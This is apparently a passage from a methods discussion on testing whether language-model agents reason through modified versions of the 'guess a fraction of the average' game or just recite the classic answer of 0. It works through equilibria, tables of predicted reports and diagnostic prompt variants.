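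The best pair of rules is 5 + 1/2 × average and 4/3 × average. An agent that solves both games reports 10 and 100. An agent that recites 0 or always chooses the lowest number reports 0 and 0, and one that applies the formula without checking the result reports 10 and 0. If the second rule were 5 + 4/3 × average, the formula would give −15. An agent that noticed this was impossible and moved to the nearest permitted number would report 0, the permitted number farthest from the right answer of 100.

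The game with a range of 30 to 100 helps distinguish the two simplest habits, repeating the classic answer of 0 and choosing the lowest permitted number. An agent that reports 0 has ignored the range and is probably repeating the classic answer. A report of 30 is only weak evidence of understanding, because 30 is also the lowest permitted number. Even shallow reasoning reaches it, since an agent starting from 50 gets 33.3 at the first step and 22.2 at the second, which is below the range and so becomes 30. This variant would be easy to add to GAMA-Bench, which already has a setting for the lowest permitted number.

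Doubts about the other players affect all of these predictions, so the prompt should rule such doubts out or ask for the equilibrium separately.

#### Measuring the response to a changing constant

An experimenter can measure how far the answers move as c changes, rather than scoring each answer as right or wrong. Fresh agents play under the rule c + 1/2 × average, with a different value of c in each group.

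| Constant | Equilibrium | One step from 50 | Two steps from 50 | Reciting 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| 10 | 20 | 35 | 27.5 | 0 |
| 15 | 30 | 40 | 35 | 0 |
| 20 | 40 | 45 | 42.5 | 0 |

Each time the constant rises by 1, the equilibrium rises by 2. An agent that takes one step raises its report by 1, and an agent that takes two steps raises it by 1.5. An agent that recites 0 or always picks 50 doesn't change its report. These rates don't depend on the agents' starting number, because changing it shifts all the reports in a column equally.

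The rate directly measures the first half of the definition. If agents average 30, 35, 40 and 45, they have not found any of the equilibria, but their averages change with the rule as one step of reasoning predicts. A single answer of 30 could have come from something other than applying the rule. To rule out the shortcut of doubling the constant, the experimenter can use a multiplier of 0.55, which makes the equilibrium rise by 2.22 instead of 2 for each unit added to the constant.

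The group average can still hide differences between agents. If half the agents solve the game and half recite 0, the average rises by 1, the same as if all of them took one step. In the first case, the individual reports would form two clusters, one of which stays at 0.

### Learned templates and familiar habits

A sceptic can accept that an agent answered 10, 60 and 100 correctly and still doubt that it understands anything. On this view, the model has learned a general method from textbooks and papers: set the target equal to the report, solve for it, and choose the top of the range if the multiplier is above 1. Correct answers to the variants would then show only that the model has memorised this method and not just the answer 0.

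No finite set of variants can exclude every template, since someone can always describe a larger one that covers all the games tested so far. But to use a larger template, an agent must also recognise which parts of the prompt matter, take the right numbers from them and notice when the range or the multiplier changes the method. An agent that does all this for any constant, multiplier and range satisfies the working definition for that family of games, whether or not its method is called a template.

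The two sides would still predict different results for a rule outside the family, such as 6 × √average with a range of 0 to 100. If everybody reports x, then x = 6√x, so x is either 36 or 0. But 0 is not an equilibrium, because a player who switches to a small positive number raises the target by more than that number and wins alone. The only equilibrium is 36, and applying the rule repeatedly from 50 gives 42.4, 39.1 and 37.5. The formula c/(1 − p) doesn't apply to this rule, but an agent that knows why the formula works can use the same idea. Failure would suggest that the agent's understanding covers only rules with a constant and a multiplier.

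Huang and colleagues recommend adjustable settings because a model may have seen the exact game before. Randomly generating the numbers addresses only that problem. If each new prompt just draws a different multiplier between 0 and 1, the answer is always 0, so the settings have to change the answer too.

Failure is just as easy to overinterpret, because one wrong answer doesn't prove that a language model can't understand the rule. People also carry familiar habits into new games, as Grosskopf and Nagel's students did when they raised their numbers on moving to a game in which 0 could never lose. Kader and Lee estimate only 0.36 steps for people in the 4/3 game, and they cite an earlier experiment with a multiplier of 1.3 in which the estimate for people was zero. Few would conclude that these people could not understand the rule.

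Failures may also come from the test itself. Kader and Lee compare their results with a 2025 study by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, which found that reasoning models performed inconsistently on variations of puzzles. Lawsen argued in a reply that many of the failures came from limits on answer length and from unsolvable puzzles. Kader and Lee note that their own games don't have these problems, but an experimenter who forbids reasoning or cuts off long answers could create similar ones.

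A pattern of errors distinguishes recall from poor arithmetic better than a single error does. Arithmetic mistakes should scatter around the right answer and become more common as the numbers get harder. Recall should produce many reports of 0, mostly in games that resemble the classic one, and should cause no errors where 0 is correct. If 20% of agents report 0 under 5 + 1/2 × average but almost none do so when the same equation appears as a problem about prices, the models can do the mathematics and the errors come from recalling the classic game.

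A further test is to warn agents in the prompt that the rule may differ from the famous version, without explaining how. If reports of 0 fall from 20% to 2% and reports near 10 rise, most of the agents that had reported 0 were able to solve the game but relied on the familiar answer by default. If random numbers replace the zeros instead, the agents rejected the familiar answer without being able to solve the new game.
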